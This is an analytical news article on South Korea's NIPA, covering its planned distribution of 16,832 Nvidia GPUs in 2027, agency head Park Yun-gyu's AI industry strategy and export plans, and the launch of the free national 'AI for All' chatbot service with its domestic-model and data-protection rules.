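NIPA plans to distribute 16,832 GPUs in 2027. Won Sang-ho, head of its AI infrastructure division, presented the plan at the agency's annual results event on 26 November (최, 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*).

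| Nvidia chip | Number | Status in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | 2,296 | Running |
| B200 | 8,160 | Running |
| B300 | 4,360 | Available in stages from 2027 |
| Vera Rubin | 2,016 | Available in stages from 2027 |

NIPA estimates that the 10,456 chips already running and the 6,376 to come have the combined performance of 23,688 B200s. The H200 is older and slower than the B200, so the chips now running are equivalent to fewer than 10,456 B200s. The new chips must supply the equivalent of more than 13,000 B200s, which is most of the total.

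The new chips come from a 2.08 trillion won purchase through Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group. The ministry originally aimed for 15,000 B200s. Rising memory and storage prices increased the cost, but by choosing newer models the ministry expected 9,704 chips to match about 19,000 B200s, Digital Today reported. The three companies will keep 3,328 of the chips for their own cloud services.

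NIPA will divide its GPUs among three tracks. The first is for the independent AI foundation model project, and the second is for national AI projects, which include ministries' plans to adopt AI and important research. The third is for companies, universities and research institutes that request GPUs. NIPA will favour applicants that already have training data and staff and can start at once.

NIPA also plans to take back GPUs that recipients barely use. A recipient that uses 20% or less of its capacity in each of the first two months must submit a plan for using more. If usage stays low, NIPA can give the GPUs to someone else, but only after the recipient has had a chance to explain and the case has been reviewed. The threshold is lenient, since a recipient could leave three-quarters of its capacity idle and still pass.

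### Park's view of the AI industry

Park argued in a speech on 18 November that it was time to move beyond spending huge sums on ever larger models. He expected competition to shift to the results industry gets from AI agents and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. He thought this would help Korean companies because the ability to apply AI would matter more, according to 최 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 박윤규 원장 "K-AI 실크로드 개척할 때"*.

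This is in some tension with NIPA's own work, since the agency helps run a contest to build large models and is preparing another frontier project. The two are compatible if Korea needs a good model of its own mainly as a base for industrial products. But the project's target of 95% of the best models' performance still commits the government to keeping up with companies that spend far more.

He also wants Korean companies to sell AI to emerging economies that worry about depending on big technology companies. He called Korea their most trustworthy partner because it could help them keep control of their technology while modernising their industries. He calls this strategy the "K-AI Silk Road". NIPA would connect Korean firms with local partners, trial projects and contracts, using money from multilateral development banks and global funds. Park said that interest in Korean models was growing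 in discussions with the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and regional bodies, but in the speech as reported he mentioned no resulting contracts.

Park said on 26 November that most South Korean organisations still use AI to help with existing tasks rather than to create new value. He wants 2027 to bring a "true transformation", in which companies change how they organise work and become more productive. His slogan for this is "AI native". In January he had said that 2026 would show which AI investments produced business results and which did not.

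### AI for All

Park called AI for All (모두의 AI) an important platform linking policy and industry. The service will give everyone in Korea a free chatbot and, in time, agents that can deal with public services for them. As of early December 2026, the ministry had set the launch for 15 December, and SK Telecom, KT and Kakao were putting their versions through a final review, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

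The government wants to narrow the gap between people who pay for powerful AI and people who do not. Of roughly 23 million Koreans who use generative AI, about 21 million rely on free versions of foreign services, which limit daily use. The ministry chose the three providers from six consortia on 28 August and gave them 512 B200 GPUs to share, as 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는* reported. The presentation round was scored out of 100, with 50 points for making the service accessible and attracting users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for contributions to the Korean AI industry.

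Each company is building on services that people already use. SK Telecom will offer AI by phone call and text message as well as in an app, partly to reach older people. Kakao will put its version in KakaoTalk, and KT will add the same features to its television service and the web portal Daum.

The essential functions must be free and unlimited, though providers can run ads or charge for specialised features. At least half of the AI must come from Korean models that meet the government's standard of independence, and at least 30% from models made by other Korean companies. Providers may use foreign models only for tasks that Korean ones cannot yet do well, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*.

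These rules support the domestic industry, but could make the service worse for users if Korean models are weaker. In August Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru, said Korean models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones. Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that AI for All had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. In the reported remarks, he did not explain how the ministry had measured this. The companies were then still testing the service with people involved in the project, so the public had had little chance to judge it.

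The service will probably start more modestly than the ministry planned. The July rules required both a general chatbot and a public-service agent in December. Park said in November that the service would centre on the chatbot this year and add specialised agents in 2027, such as ones that book KTX high-speed train tickets or tell people about public benefits. Bae said agents would be part of the service but that the finished version might not be ready until the end of 2027.

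Agents need stronger safeguards than chatbots because they use personal information and act on the user's behalf. SK Telecom, for example, plans to let users obtain 83 kinds of official certificate and get medical information based on their health records. 최 reported that NIPA and the companies were discussing privacy protection, security, and limits on inappropriate behaviour by the AI. NIPA had not announced specific rules for any of them.

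The July rules make the companies responsible for storing user data and for any leaks. The companies must get users' consent or remove identifying details before using the data to improve their services. The ministry promised to watch closely how they handle it.

Park has said very little about AI risk in his reported remarks at NIPA. The reports attribute the discussion of safeguards to the agency rather than to him, and in November he warned about dependence on big technology companies. He talked more about ethics and trustworthiness as vice minister, when promoting them was part of his job.
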